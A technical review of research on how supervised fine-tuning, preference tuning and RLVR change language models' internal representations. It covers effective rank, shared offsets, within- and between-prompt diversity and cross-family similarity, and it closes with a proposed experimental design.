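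### Average cosine similarity and shared offsets

Another common measure is the average cosine similarity between pairs of representations:

$$\bar s=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\frac{x_i\cdot x_j}{\lVert x_i\rVert\,\lVert x_j\rVert}.$$

When $\bar s$ is high, the vectors lie in a narrow cone, a property called anisotropy. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) tracks $\bar s$ together with effective rank and treats a rise in $\bar s$ towards 1 as a sign of collapse. But adding the same vector to every representation can also raise $\bar s$. For example, suppose the representations have length 1 and the cosine between any two is about 0. Adding the same vector of length 3, at right angles to all of them, raises every cosine to about 0.9 without changing the distance between any two points.

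Centring removes the shared vector, but it also makes the average cosine nearly useless for measuring spread. Centred vectors add up to zero, so if they also have equal lengths, their average cosine is always $-1/(n-1)$, however many directions they occupy. In the four-prompt example, model A has one direction and model C has two, yet both have an average of $-1/3$. Averaging the squared cosines avoids this problem. For centred vectors of equal length, that average over all pairs, including each vector with itself, is exactly $1/\mathrm{PR}$, which is 1 for A and 0.5 for C.

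Tuning does add vectors that are shared across prompts. In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) gave base and tuned models the same answers and subtracted one model's final hidden states from the other's. Averaged over each answer, the differences pointed in almost the same direction for every prompt. Their median cosine similarity to the overall mean was above 0.97 in each of the six runs measured. Preferred and rejected answers also shifted in similar directions. A ranking loss depends on the difference between two answers' scores, so it hardly penalizes a shift that lowers both by similar amounts. In four of the runs, the shared offset cut the log-probability of both kinds of answer by 15 to 65 nats per token but changed the gap between them by less than 3.

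Tuning with a loss that keeps pushing the scores apart long after the ranking is right led 14 of 17 base models to favour a single token or forms of a single word. Adding the learned offset to an untuned base model was enough to make one token dominate its answers to every held-out prompt. On fixed text, adding one vector to every row does not change the covariance matrix, so the outputs can collapse while effective rank, participation ratio and total variance stay the same.

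Ordinary DPO did not cause this failure in *ECHO*. Its offset had a length of 14, compared with 84 in a collapsing run on the same data, and a reward model scored its answers higher than the base model's on 68% of prompts. Both ordinary DPO and SFT alone still produced an offset, so raw cosine similarity may change after either stage for reasons unrelated to compression. It could even fall if the offset opposes the average vector the base model already had.

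### Effective rank from SFT to RLVR

The most direct evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who followed Tülu 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model built on Llama 3.1, through post-training. Each input supplied one row of a matrix, the last token's vector at the last layer, and they estimate that reliable spectra need about 10,000 inputs. Effective rank rose steadily during SFT, kept rising during DPO and fell steadily during RLVR. The decay exponent $\alpha$ fell during DPO, which agrees with the rise in rank. They plot the ranks but don't state the values in the text, so the directions of change are clearer than their sizes.

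A fall in rank does not necessarily indicate damage. Li and colleagues also tracked OLMo-2 and Pythia models during pretraining, where effective rank first collapsed, then grew two- to threefold, then declined. Much of the improvement in answering factual questions came during the final decline. Checkpoints with lower effective rank tended to have higher SciQ accuracy, with correlations between −0.62 and −0.89.

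Li and colleagues suggest that rank rises during SFT because the model uses the extra directions to memorize instructions. They fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B from different points in its pretraining. The models fine-tuned from later checkpoints did better on held-out conversations from the training dataset, but no better or slightly worse on a different dataset. This experiment varied the amount of pretraining, which changes much else besides rank, so it doesn't show that the added directions store memorized answers.

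Their explanation for DPO starts from its loss. Let $r_w$ and $r_l$ be $\beta\Delta$ for the preferred and the rejected answer, where $\Delta$ is the change in log-probability since the reference model. Then

$$-\log\sigma(r_w-r_l)=-\log\frac{e^{r_w}}{e^{r_w}+e^{r_l}}.$$

This has the same form as the contrastive losses that teach image models to pick out a matching example from non-matching ones. DPO would be a version with only one non-matching example. Contrastive training tends to increase the number of directions an image model uses, because the model learns more features that separate the examples.

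The analogy may not explain the rise. Contrastive image models usually compare representations directly, whereas DPO compares the probabilities of whole answers. DPO also contrasts two answers to the same prompt, so its loss doesn't explicitly push different prompts apart, as a rise in rank across inputs would require. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* showed with probes that DPO doesn't always separate even the answers it contrasts, although it might behave differently at its usual place in the training sequence.

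Li and colleagues linked the fall in rank during RLVR to behaviour using pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. They estimated it from 512 answers per problem on AMC-23, a set of competition mathematics problems. After 2,400 steps of RLVR, the model scored higher than the DPO model it started from at pass@16 but lower at pass@256.

Two models can swap ranks as $k$ grows. Suppose one model always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest, so it scores 60% for every $k$. Another model that solves each problem in 1% of attempts scores 15% at pass@16 but 92% at pass@256. The reversal in Tülu therefore suggests that RLVR made good answers more reliable but lost some rare solutions.

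Li and colleagues call their findings primarily correlational. They did not change the rank and observe what happened to the answers. The post-training result also comes from a single sequence of stages, in which the training data and the loss change together, so it can't establish that DPO generally raises rank or that RLVR generally lowers it.

*How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) used a different measure and gives almost the opposite impression. It measured the distance between a model's average activations at the final prompt token for examples with and without a concept, such as refusal, and compared that distance before and after training. SFT reduced several of these distances, while RLVR mostly preserved them.

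The two results are compatible because the length of one direction and the number of directions are separate quantities. Shrinking a strong concept direction evens out the spectrum, which can raise the effective rank, as in the example where the largest eigenvalue fell from 17 to 1. Neither study has shown that this happened in Tülu, but because it could have, the rise in rank does not prove that SFT made the representations richer.

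*Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that rank fell over four rounds of SFT. But the starting value, 74% of the maximum possible, is implausibly high, and the paper describes its experiments in too little detail for its finding to outweigh the Tülu result.

### How rank can rise while answers narrow

Output diversity falls most during SFT and DPO, when Li and colleagues found that effective rank across inputs rises, and changes little during RLVR, when they found that it falls. Differences between model families can't fully explain this mismatch, because Fortier and colleagues found strongly convergent answers in Tülu 3 after SFT, and Li and colleagues started their RLVR run from Tülu 3's DPO checkpoint. Effective rank across inputs is a poor proxy for the diversity of a model's answers.

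One way to reconcile the results is to split the variance. Suppose a model gives $k$ answers to each of $m$ prompts, and let $h_{ij}$ be the representation of answer $j$ to prompt $i$. Let $\bar h_i$ be the mean for prompt $i$ and $\bar h$ the mean over everything. Then

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{mk}\sum_{i,j}\lVert h_{ij}-\bar h\rVert^2}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\frac1m\sum_i\lVert\bar h_i-\bar h\rVert^2}_{\text{between prompts}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{mk}\sum_{i,j}\lVert h_{ij}-\bar h_i\rVert^2}_{\text{within prompts}}.$$

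The cross terms vanish because the deviations from each prompt's mean sum to zero. The covariance matrix splits the same way, $\Sigma=\Sigma_B+\Sigma_W$, so each part also has its own effective rank.

Consider a hypothetical model whose representations vary along four directions. Before tuning, its representations of different prompts vary mainly along one direction, while those of its answers to any one prompt vary along all four. After tuning, the prompt representations vary along all four directions, and those of the answers to any one prompt vary mainly along one.

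| | Variances before | Variances after | Total | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between prompts | 17, 1, 1, 1 | 7, 7, 7, 7 | 20 → 28 | 1.8 → 4.0 |
| Within prompts | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 8 → 2 | 4.0 → 1.8 |
| Both together | 19, 3, 3, 3 | 8.7, 7.1, 7.1, 7.1 | 28 → 30 | 2.7 → 4.0 |

The variance among answers to the same prompt falls by three quarters, but the effective rank of all the answers pooled together rises from 2.7 to 4.0.

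Tuning could plausibly have such an effect. When a base model is given a request for a metaphor, its predictions may be split between an answer, another request and a web page, and that split may look much the same for many requests. A tuned model might already favor a river when the topic is time and a window when it is hope. The representations of the two requests would then lie further apart, while those of repeated answers to each would lie closer together.

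In Li and colleagues' set-up, each row is a separate input that the model reads once. The within-prompt part is therefore zero both before and after tuning, and their effective rank measures only variation between inputs. A model's growing preference for one answer affects this measure only if it also changes how the model represents the inputs.

The split does not remove the tension entirely, because Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF can also make the *text* of answers to different prompts more alike. But answers to different questions might share a tone and structure while the model's internal representations of those questions remain well separated. Measuring all of these quantities on the same model and prompts would show whether this happens.

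Estimating the split from a few answers per prompt requires a correction for sampling. The mean of $k$ answers still contains $1/k$ of the within-prompt variance, which inflates the between-prompt part. In the example above, with four answers per prompt and a true between-prompt variance of 20, the estimate would be about 22 before tuning. If tuning reduced only the within-prompt variance, from 8 to 2, the estimate would drop to 20.5, as if the prompts had moved closer together. Subtracting the estimated within-prompt variance divided by $k$ removes this bias, provided that the within-prompt variance is estimated by dividing by $k-1$ instead of $k$.

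Jalali, Ospanov and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Vendi Score*, developed a similar split for entropy. The ordinary Vendi score applies the effective-rank formula to a table of similarities between outputs, and a related score, RKE, does the same with the participation ratio. For outputs $X$ and prompts $T$, their decomposition is

$$H(X)=H(X\mid T)+I(X;T),$$

where $H(X\mid T)$ reflects the variety that the model adds and $I(X;T)$ the variety that comes from the prompts.

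Suppose a model answers four unrelated prompts four times each. In the first case, it gives the same answer every time it sees a given prompt, but a different answer for each prompt. In the second, it gives the same set of four different answers to every prompt. The ordinary Vendi score is 4 in both cases because there are four distinct answers overall. The conditional score is 1 in the first case and 4 in the second.

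Jalali and colleagues use the scores to evaluate generated images and text. The scores should also work on a model's hidden states, but the states would need centring first, because a large shared vector would otherwise make them look nearly identical.

The conditional scores also show that a base model can be less diverse than its training data. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) gave OLMo, Pythia and GPT-Neo the beginnings of training texts and found that their continuations were less varied than the real ones, even with unrestricted sampling. Always choosing the most probable token almost tripled OLMo's shortfall in variety.

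### Spread across answers to one prompt

No study published by late 2026 appears to report how much a model's hidden states vary across repeated answers to the same prompt before and after preference tuning. This is a serious gap because that variation is the internal measure most closely related to the loss of output diversity.

*Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) used a pretrained model's hidden states to reward answers to the same prompt that differed from one another. Adding this bonus to reinforcement learning kept pass@k competitive with both the base model and an ordinary training run at every $k$. So differences between hidden states carry useful information about differences between answers, at least on tasks with checkable solutions.

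The nearest measurement made during training comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In *Right Makes Might*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) sampled several solutions to each maths problem from Qwen3 models and compared the last-layer states of the correct ones. The average cosine similarity was about 0.4 during the reasoning, 0.84 at the token just before the marker for the final answer, and above 0.9 within the answer. Much of that rise must come from the text, since correct solutions to a problem end with the same answer. A study that compared only the end of each solution would miss most of the variety in the model's reasoning.

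In an ordinary RLVR run with the 4-billion-parameter model, similarity at the token before the answer rose early in training, then dropped sharply around steps 400 to 500, so the states did not keep narrowing as training continued. The cosines were computed without centring, however, and a change in a shared offset could account for part of these changes.

Wang and colleagues then added a loss that pulled the states of correct solutions together at that token. Average accuracy on eight benchmarks rose from 52% to 58%, and pass@k improved for most values of $k$ up to 32. Narrowing the states at one position therefore did not reduce the number of problems the model could solve. But the benefit may not come from the narrowing, because a loss that pushed all solutions apart also raised accuracy. On four of the benchmarks, average accuracy was 42% without an extra loss, 45% with the loss that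 pushed all solutions apart, and 50% with the one that pulled correct solutions together.

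## Whether tuned models become more alike inside

Researchers have compared the activations of hundreds of pairs of language models, but no published study appears to show whether models from different families become more alike after tuning. Tuned models resemble one another to some degree, but base models do too, which makes the resemblance hard to attribute to tuning.

### The similarity that pretraining leaves behind

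In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical picture of the world, even if the models differ in architecture, data or type of input. Two base models may therefore be quite similar before tuning, and any effect of tuning is a change from that starting point.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) separates three claims that are easy to confuse: that different models share a structure, that the shared structure is growing, and that it reflects reality. Only the second claim is relevant to whether preference tuning makes models' representations converge.

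The evidence that models become more alike as they become more capable depends on the measure of similarity. Neighbour overlap still increased with capability after calibration, but Shi and colleagues regard convergence in global structure as an open question. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) found that newer language models also align better with vision models as they improve, if the image captions are clean and informative. Even then, a language model and a vision model were much less alike than two models of the same kind.

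Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer a reason why models might agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on longer distances. They treat each representation as a sum of directions, one for each attribute of the input. For the Golden Gate Bridge, these would include one for tourist attractions and one for transport infrastructure. Strong models agree on which attributes apply, so they largely agree on neighbours, but they may weight the attributes differently. If this is right, tuning could make many models give more weight to the same attribute, such as whether a request should be refused. That would raise global similarity scores but might leave the neighbours mostly unchanged.

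In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) compared the internal representations of 16 models, from early text encoders to recent Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. On web text, the average RSA between two models was about 0.53. It was still 0.31 on lists of made-up words, which have no meaning, so some of the similarity must come from simpler properties such as spelling or length.

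Adding or removing a negation in the sentences given to only one of the two models cut RSA from 0.43 to 0.18. Swapping who did what to whom barely changed RSA, which suggests that the similarity on the swapped sentences mostly reflected the words in them.

Agreement was much weaker among close neighbours. When Wu and Khosla looked only at each text's nearest 0.5% of neighbours, the correlation was about 0.10. This figure is hard to interpret because the calculation includes a pair of texts if they are close in either model. A pair that is far apart in one model is therefore included only if it is close in the other, which lowers the correlation. For two unrelated models, it could be as low as −0.6. Another version of the score, which gives pairs smoothly declining weights based on both models, avoids this problem and shows the same pattern, so the weaker local agreement is probably real.

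### Tuned models compared with one another

*Convergence Without Understanding* studied 16 models, all instruction-tuned, from eight families and with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. It compared their activations at the last token of the prompt on 800 problems, 200 each on school maths, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations. The table shows averages over the 91 pairs among the 14 smaller models.

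| Comparison | CKA |
|---|---|
| Problems that at most 4 of the 14 models solved | 0.897 |
| Problems that at least 10 solved | 0.830 |
| Layers before the decision | 0.875 |
| Layers after the decision | 0.274 |
| The same designs with random weights | 0.864 |
| The trained models, in the comparison with random weights | 0.612 |

The "decision" is the layer at which a simple classifier can first tell, better than chance, whether the model will answer correctly.

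The models' activations were more alike on problems that most of the models failed. Maths was the exception, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. The paper suggests that this is because arithmetic allows fewer ways of reaching the right answer. Pairs of models also had a higher CKA on problems where their answers differed (0.951) than on problems where they agreed (0.906). Similar answers therefore don't reliably indicate similar activations, at least on these tasks.

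Scores near 0.9 may not reflect anything the models learned, since networks with random weights reached 0.864. Ordinary CKA is also biased upwards in small samples. The problems came from four sets with recognizable formats, which even an untrained network might tell apart.

The drop after the decision is large but uncertain, because the paper also gives an average CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274 for the layers after the decision. The paper reports a CKA of exactly 0 at the embedding layer, where tokens first become vectors, and attributes this to the models' different vocabularies. A likelier reason is that every prompt ended with the same token, which would leave no variation to compare.

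Debiased CKA scores on general text are far lower. A small experiment posted on an online forum compared six models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, apparently all base models, on 10,000 passages. For each pair of models, it computed debiased CKA for 81 pairs of layers.

| Pair | Highest CKA | Average CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B and Pythia 1.4B | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Gemma 2B and Qwen 1.5B | 0.22 | 0.11 |
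| Llama 3B and Pythia 2.8B | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3B and Gemma 2B | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Llama 1B and Llama 3B | 0.91 | 0.61 |

The scores between families were low but higher than in any of the 500 shuffles of the passages. The 0.91 within the Llama family came from the first layer. This fits with *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025), which found that models in the same family usually arrange their token embeddings in similar ways. But the last layers of the two Llama models scored 0.89, so the resemblance is not limited to the input.

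The experiment then tested whether a linear map between models could transfer a classifier from one to the other. A news-topic classifier was 97% accurate when transferred from the smaller Llama to the larger one, but only 71% from Gemma to Qwen. A classifier for positive and negative reviews was near chance between Gemma and Qwen. Models with a debiased CKA of about 0.2 can evidently have very little practical similarity, although this evidence comes from only one cross-family pair.

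Two models from the same family can still have a low similarity score. Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, compared 23 models on 1,000 Wikipedia passages and averaged ordinary CKA over all pairs of layers. The least similar pair was two sizes of the tuned Gemma 3, which scored 0.11. They scored only 0.29 when each layer was compared with its best match in the other model. A few very strong directions in one of the models could produce these low scores, as they can in any CKA comparison.

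Potter and colleagues also had the models play games and write together. Success at guessing a partner's secret word was about 66% higher in the most similar pairs than in the least similar, while their joint writing was less novel. Internal similarity may therefore affect how varied a group of models is. But the 276 pairs include each model paired with itself, and those pairs are at or near the top of the similarity range, so some of the effect may come from models being good at guessing words from their own clues.

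### Matching people is a different question

Some studies compare models with people instead of with one another. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) asked each of 77 open models 35,000 questions about 128 everyday objects. For each question, the model chose which of two objects was more similar to a third. The researchers used the answers to build a map for each model in which similar objects lie close together, then used Procrustes alignment to compare it with a map based on human judgements.

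Instruction tuning was a better predictor of a good match with people than any other factor tested, including model size. In the few model families with public checkpoints from several training stages, the match tended to improve with SFT and DPO and changed less with RLVR.

But the maps are built from the models' answers, not their activations. Base models are worse at following such questions, so their answers are noisier. A noisier map will match the human one less well even if the base model represents the objects as accurately as the tuned one.

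Comparing models with brain recordings avoids this problem because the models only have to read. *Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain* (Aw, Montariol and colleagues, 2023) tested 8 untuned and 17 instruction-tuned models. The researchers fitted a linear regression from each layer's activations to recordings of people reading or listening to the same text, and scored each model by its best layer. Tuning improved predictions of new recordings by 6.2% on average. It did not improve the match between how improbable a word was under the model and how slowly people read it.

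Aw and colleagues tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model twice on the same examples, once with the instructions and once without, to find the source of the gain. Brain alignment rose in both cases, but more with the instructions, so extra training data explains part of the gain. The study has little bearing on preference tuning because only one of the tuned models it describes had gone through RLHF.

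Later findings are mixed. *Task-conditioned probing of instruction-tuned multimodal LLMs* (2025) reports better brain alignment for instruction-tuned models that process video. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about human-likeness in general. Both can be right, because a model can match people in one respect and not in another.

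Even a clear improvement would not show that the models had converged. Suppose RSA gives correlations of $r_A$ and $r_B$ between two models and human judgements. The correlation between the models, $r_{AB}$, can then lie anywhere in the range

$$r_Ar_B\pm\sqrt{(1-r_A^2)(1-r_B^2)}.$$

If each model's table of distances correlates 0.6 with the human table, the correlation between the two models' tables can be anywhere in the range $0.36\pm0.64$, or from −0.28 to 1. The range is this wide because only part of each model's table follows the human table, and the remainders of the two models may be identical, unrelated or opposed.

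Two models can therefore become more similar to people while becoming less similar to each other. For example, tuning might raise each model's correlation with people from 0.5 to 0.6 while lowering their correlation with each other from 0.9 to 0.4. If their remainders were unrelated both before and after tuning, the correlation between the models would rise from 0.25 to 0.36. But that assumption is doubtful for models that learned from similar text and make similar mistakes.

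### The missing comparison

The direct test is how the similarity $s$ between models A and B, from different families, changes with tuning:

$$\Delta=s(A_{\text{tuned}},B_{\text{tuned}})-s(A_{\text{base}},B_{\text{base}}).$$

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to report $\Delta$ across families using RSA, CKA or Procrustes distance. Researchers have made similar comparisons of outputs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, for example, compared the errors shared by pairs of base models with those shared by pairs of tuned models.

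*Convergence Without Understanding* comes close to testing this. As a check on its main result, it also tested four base models, one each from the Qwen, Mistral, LLaMA and Gemma families. Their CKA was 0.962 on hard problems and 0.827 on easy ones, compared with 0.897 and 0.830 for the tuned models. This might suggest that tuning makes models less alike on hard problems.

That conclusion would be premature. The figures for base models are averages over 6 pairs of models, while those for tuned models are averages over 91. The "hard" problems also differ between the two groups, since each group's set is defined by its own models' failures. The main study included tuned models with the same names and sizes as the four base models, so a matched comparison should need little new data.

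In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied an even more suitable set of 23 models, which included ten base models and their tuned versions. In each model, they found the units that best distinguished sycophantic answers, which defer to the user's opinion, from other answers. They summarized those units' activity in a few dimensions and compared the models using canonical correlation.

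| Pair | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| A base model and its tuned version | 0.754 |
| Two models from the same family | 0.627 |
| Two models from different families | 0.480 |
| Randomly chosen units | 0.222 |

A tuned model resembled its own base model more than it resembled models from other families, so family seems to matter more than tuning. But the cross-family average mixes base and tuned models, so it doesn't show whether tuning brought the families closer. The method also guarantees some agreement, because it selects units in every model to predict the same labels.

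Studies of how tuning changes individual properties give no consistent sign of convergence. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) examined eight base models and their tuned versions. The effective number of dimensions in the part of the representation most relevant to prediction ranged from 2.9 to 7.2 in the base models and from 3.6 to 5.0 in the tuned ones. The models became more alike in how many dimensions they used, but they may still use different ones, just as two models with one direction each can have a CKA of 0.

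*Whether, Not Which* (2026) measured how cleanly models separate texts by emotion, using a silhouette score that is higher when groups are more distinct. Tuning raised the score from 0.044 to 0.091 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model but lowered it from 0.089 to 0.038 in a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. This reversed the models' order and slightly widened the gap between them.

*From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) compared the directions that represent analogies in base and tuned models. At the best-matching pair of layers, the cosine between them was 0.94 to 0.97 in Qwen models, 0.37 to 0.66 in Gemma models and 0.30 in a Llama model. When the comparison used the same layer in both versions, Qwen's cosines fell to between 0.17 and 0.46, so its directions were less stable than the best-matching layers suggest. The amount of change still differed between families, but comparing each model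 with its own base does not measure whether the families became more like each other.

### How much convergence drift allows

How far each model drifts from its base limits how much tuning can change the similarity between them. If tuning moves model A by a CKA angle of $\theta_A$ and model B by $\theta_B$, the angle between them can change by at most $\theta_A+\theta_B$, by the triangle inequality. For example, two base models with a CKA of 0.5 are 60° apart, so if both drift by $\theta$ on the same prompts, the angle between the tuned models is between $60°-2\theta$ and $60°+2\theta$.

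| CKA of each model with its base | Limits on CKA between the tuned models |
|---|---|
| 0.9993 | 0.43 to 0.56 |
| 0.99 | 0.24 to 0.72 |
| 0.9 | 0 to 0.99 |

The first row uses the lowest score that Runwal and colleagues found for RLVR, so on inputs like theirs, RLVR could make models only slightly more or less alike. There are no comparable scores for preference tuning on open-ended prompts. Even a CKA of 0.9 with the base would be consistent with almost any outcome, whether the models became more alike or less alike.

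Wang, Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to repeat itself more or less often, and to be more or less sycophantic. They measured how much the directions associated with each behaviour overlapped with those in the base model, where 1 means complete overlap. The average was 0.94 after DPO and 0.75 after SFT. If production training follows the same pattern, SFT may be more likely than DPO to make models' internal representations converge or diverge.

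Convergence is also more likely in some parts of a model than in others. It is unlikely to be large in the token embeddings, since their arrangement in tuned Llama 3 models correlates almost perfectly with that in the base models. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) compared the base and tuned versions of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. The two versions had similar activations at matching depths on web text, but their later layers differed on prompts that gave instructions. A cross-family study that used only web text could therefore miss a real effect. A study could also miss one if it never had the models read their own answers, because G. and Lindsey saw the largest changes in direction when models did so.

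### Rival explanations for a positive result

If a matched comparison found convergence, preference tuning would be only one possible cause. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) similarly acknowledges that every difference between its models could come from tuning, family or developer.

Comparing each tuned model with its own base helps rule out architecture and pretraining data as explanations for a rise in similarity. Both affect how alike two models are to begin with, but tuning changes neither, so they can't explain the rise by themselves. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found higher CKA among three models with the usual chatbot architecture than between any of them and FLAN-T5, which has a different design. It also suggests that shared patterns in pretraining text explain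 much of the similarity.

If tuned models do become more alike inside, the cause could be shared tuning data rather than the training method. Developers often use the same public collections of instructions and preferences, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* suggests this as the reason tuned models' errors are more alike. Shared data could also explain the growing similarity that Qiu and colleagues found between the outputs of Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, since one institute developed both.

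Models can also converge by imitating the same teacher. The formula for human judgements allows a firmer conclusion here, because a student may match its teacher very closely. If two students each correlate 0.95 with the same teacher, they must correlate at least 0.805 with each other. Measuring $\Delta$ from the SFT checkpoint to the DPO checkpoint would exclude imitation during SFT, but not during preference tuning, where a teacher may write the answers being compared or judge which is better.

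Normally only tuned models receive input in chat format, which could make their representations more similar even if their knowledge has not changed. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt makes base models answer too, but the examples also change the input. Qiu and colleagues prompted their base models this way, so they did not treat those models as directly comparable with the later stages.

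Tuned models usually score higher on benchmarks, and the Platonic Representation Hypothesis would suggest that they might converge simply because they are more capable. But Runwal and colleagues found that RLVR can improve scores without much internal change. Success doesn't always go with similarity either. Outside maths, the models in *Convergence Without Understanding* were most alike on problems they failed. Capability would be a more convincing explanation if more capable base models were also more alike, on the same prompts and by the same measure.

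## Designing a test for representational collapse

A small team could run the missing comparison of models from different families before and after preference tuning. It could use released checkpoints to test whether production training changes models' activations. To find out what causes a change, the team would also need to do its own short tuning runs on data it controls.

### Choosing models

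Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 are good models to start with because both have public checkpoints for every stage of post-training. *Tülu 3* lists checkpoints with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all built on Meta's Llama 3.1.

Both families come from the Allen Institute for AI, so they may share prompts, answers or judges, which could make them more alike. According to *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), GPT-4o scored the answers in Tülu 3's preference data. Karouzos and colleagues report that a GPT model also judged some of the pairs for Olmo 3's Instruct line.

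Other developers have released fewer complete sequences. *Answering in the User's Variety* (Kou, Li and colleagues, 2026) follows ten model lines with every stage public, nine of them from the same institute. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses a more varied set of seven, including SmolLM2, InternLM2 and Zephyr, each with a base, an SFT and a later checkpoint. The later stage is DPO in some lines and another kind of reinforcement learning in others, so it does not always isolate preference tuning.

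### Crossing base models with preference data

Released models differ in their base, data and training method at the same time. To separate these effects, the team could take eight base models from different developers, train them on one SFT dataset, and then run DPO from each SFT checkpoint separately on each of two preference datasets, P and Q. That makes 8 SFT runs and 16 DPO runs with identical settings.

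| Example pair | Base | Preference data | What a change in similarity after SFT reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama with P, Qwen with P | Different | Same | Preference tuning plus shared data |
| Llama with P, Qwen with Q | Different | Different | Preference tuning without shared preference data |
| Llama with P, Llama with Q | Same | Different | How far the choice of data pulls models apart |

Pairs with the same base cannot show convergence, because they start from the same SFT checkpoint and can only move apart.

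Part of this grid already exists. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on the same SFT data, then ran DPO on five preference datasets with the same settings. They compared the resulting models' benchmark scores but not their activations. *7B Fully Open Source Moxin-LLM/VLM* (2024) describes another base model tuned on Tülu 3's SFT and preference data.

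The two preference datasets should differ in who judged the answers as well as in their prompts. GPT-4 rated the answers in UltraFeedback and GPT-4o rated those in Tülu 3's data, so models tuned on these two datasets might converge because the judges are similar. HelpSteer avoids this problem by using human ratings, but it raised the two models' average benchmark scores by less than half a point in Djuhera and colleagues' runs, compared with three to four points for Tülu 3's data. Its effect might therefore be too small to measure. A pilot run should check that each dataset reduces output diversity, and both should contribute the same number of pairs.

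At least two of the base models need repeat runs with different random seeds, because a single run could easily give a misleading estimate. Kou and colleagues reran DPO four times from the released SFT checkpoint of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, with extra pairs that rewarded matching the user's dialect. Their measure of dialect matching rose by 0.090 in one run and by 0.023 to 0.030 in the other three.

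### Inputs and recordings

Each checkpoint needs three sets of inputs:

- **Open-ended prompts.** 500 requests with many good answers, such as metaphors, names and story openings, with 16 sampled answers to each.
- **Single-answer prompts.** 500 questions with one correct answer, also with 16 samples each. Comparing only the correct samples removes the effect of making fewer mistakes.
- **Fixed text.** 10,000 varied passages that every model reads, for measuring drift and across-prompt spread.

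The sampling temperature should be 1, with no cut-off for improbable tokens, since a cut-off would itself remove variety.

The representations of 16 answers to one prompt vary around their mean in at most 15 directions, so a rank computed for a single prompt cannot exceed 15. Pooling these deviations across 500 prompts allows up to 7,500 directions, more than the 4,096 hidden dimensions of a typical 7-billion-parameter model. The variance split from the discussion of spread then separates variation between prompts from variation within them.

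Less varied text produces less varied activations, so within-prompt spread should be measured on the same text for both checkpoints. For each base model, the SFT and DPO checkpoints should both be run on the 16 answers that the SFT checkpoint generated. If the DPO checkpoint's activations still vary less, differences in the text can't be the cause.

Recording four layers is enough, at a quarter, half and three quarters of the depth and at the end, if the team fixes them in advance. The choice of token positions matters more. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked models whether a person or an AI had written a text, then swapped activations between training stages to find where their judgements had changed. In the two models with checkpoints for every stage, the states that carried the change from mid-depth onward were at the positions after the text, not within it. Averaging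 over a prompt's tokens could miss such a change.

The recordings should include the last token of the user's text, the last token before the answer, and the end of the answer's first sentence. Storing the last position at four layers for 16,000 answers takes about half a gigabyte per model. Running the prompts in both plain text and chat format helps distinguish the effects of training from those of a change in format.

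### The estimate of convergence

For two base models $i$ and $j$, let $B$, $S$ and $T$ denote their base, SFT and preference-tuned checkpoints, and let $s$ be a similarity score that the team has calibrated by shuffling the prompts. With eight base models there are 28 pairs, and the average change from base to tuned is

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{28}\sum_{i<j}\left[s(T_i,T_j)-s(B_i,B_j)\right].$$

Adding and subtracting the SFT pairs splits it into two parts:

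$$\Delta=\underbrace{\frac{1}{28}\sum_{i<j}\left[s(T_i,T_j)-s(S_i,S_j)\right]}_{\Delta_{\text{pref}}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{28}\sum_{i<j}\left[s(S_i,S_j)-s(B_i,B_j)\right]}_{\Delta_{\text{SFT}}}.$$

Only $\Delta_{\text{pref}}$ measures what preference tuning adds. The team should compute it once for models tuned on the same preference data and once for models tuned on different data. The different-data value shows whether preference tuning makes their representations converge even when the models learn from different comparisons, and the difference between the two values is the effect of sharing data.

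The SFT checkpoints have also had less training in total, so a stricter control is to continue SFT on the preferred answers alone for as many steps as DPO takes. If those models converge just as much, the cause is the text of the preferred answers, not comparing them with rejected ones.

The calibrated score of Gröger and colleagues replaces negative values with zero. This is sensible for a single score but biases an average of differences, because noise can then push a weak similarity up but not below zero. The values should stay unclipped until after averaging.

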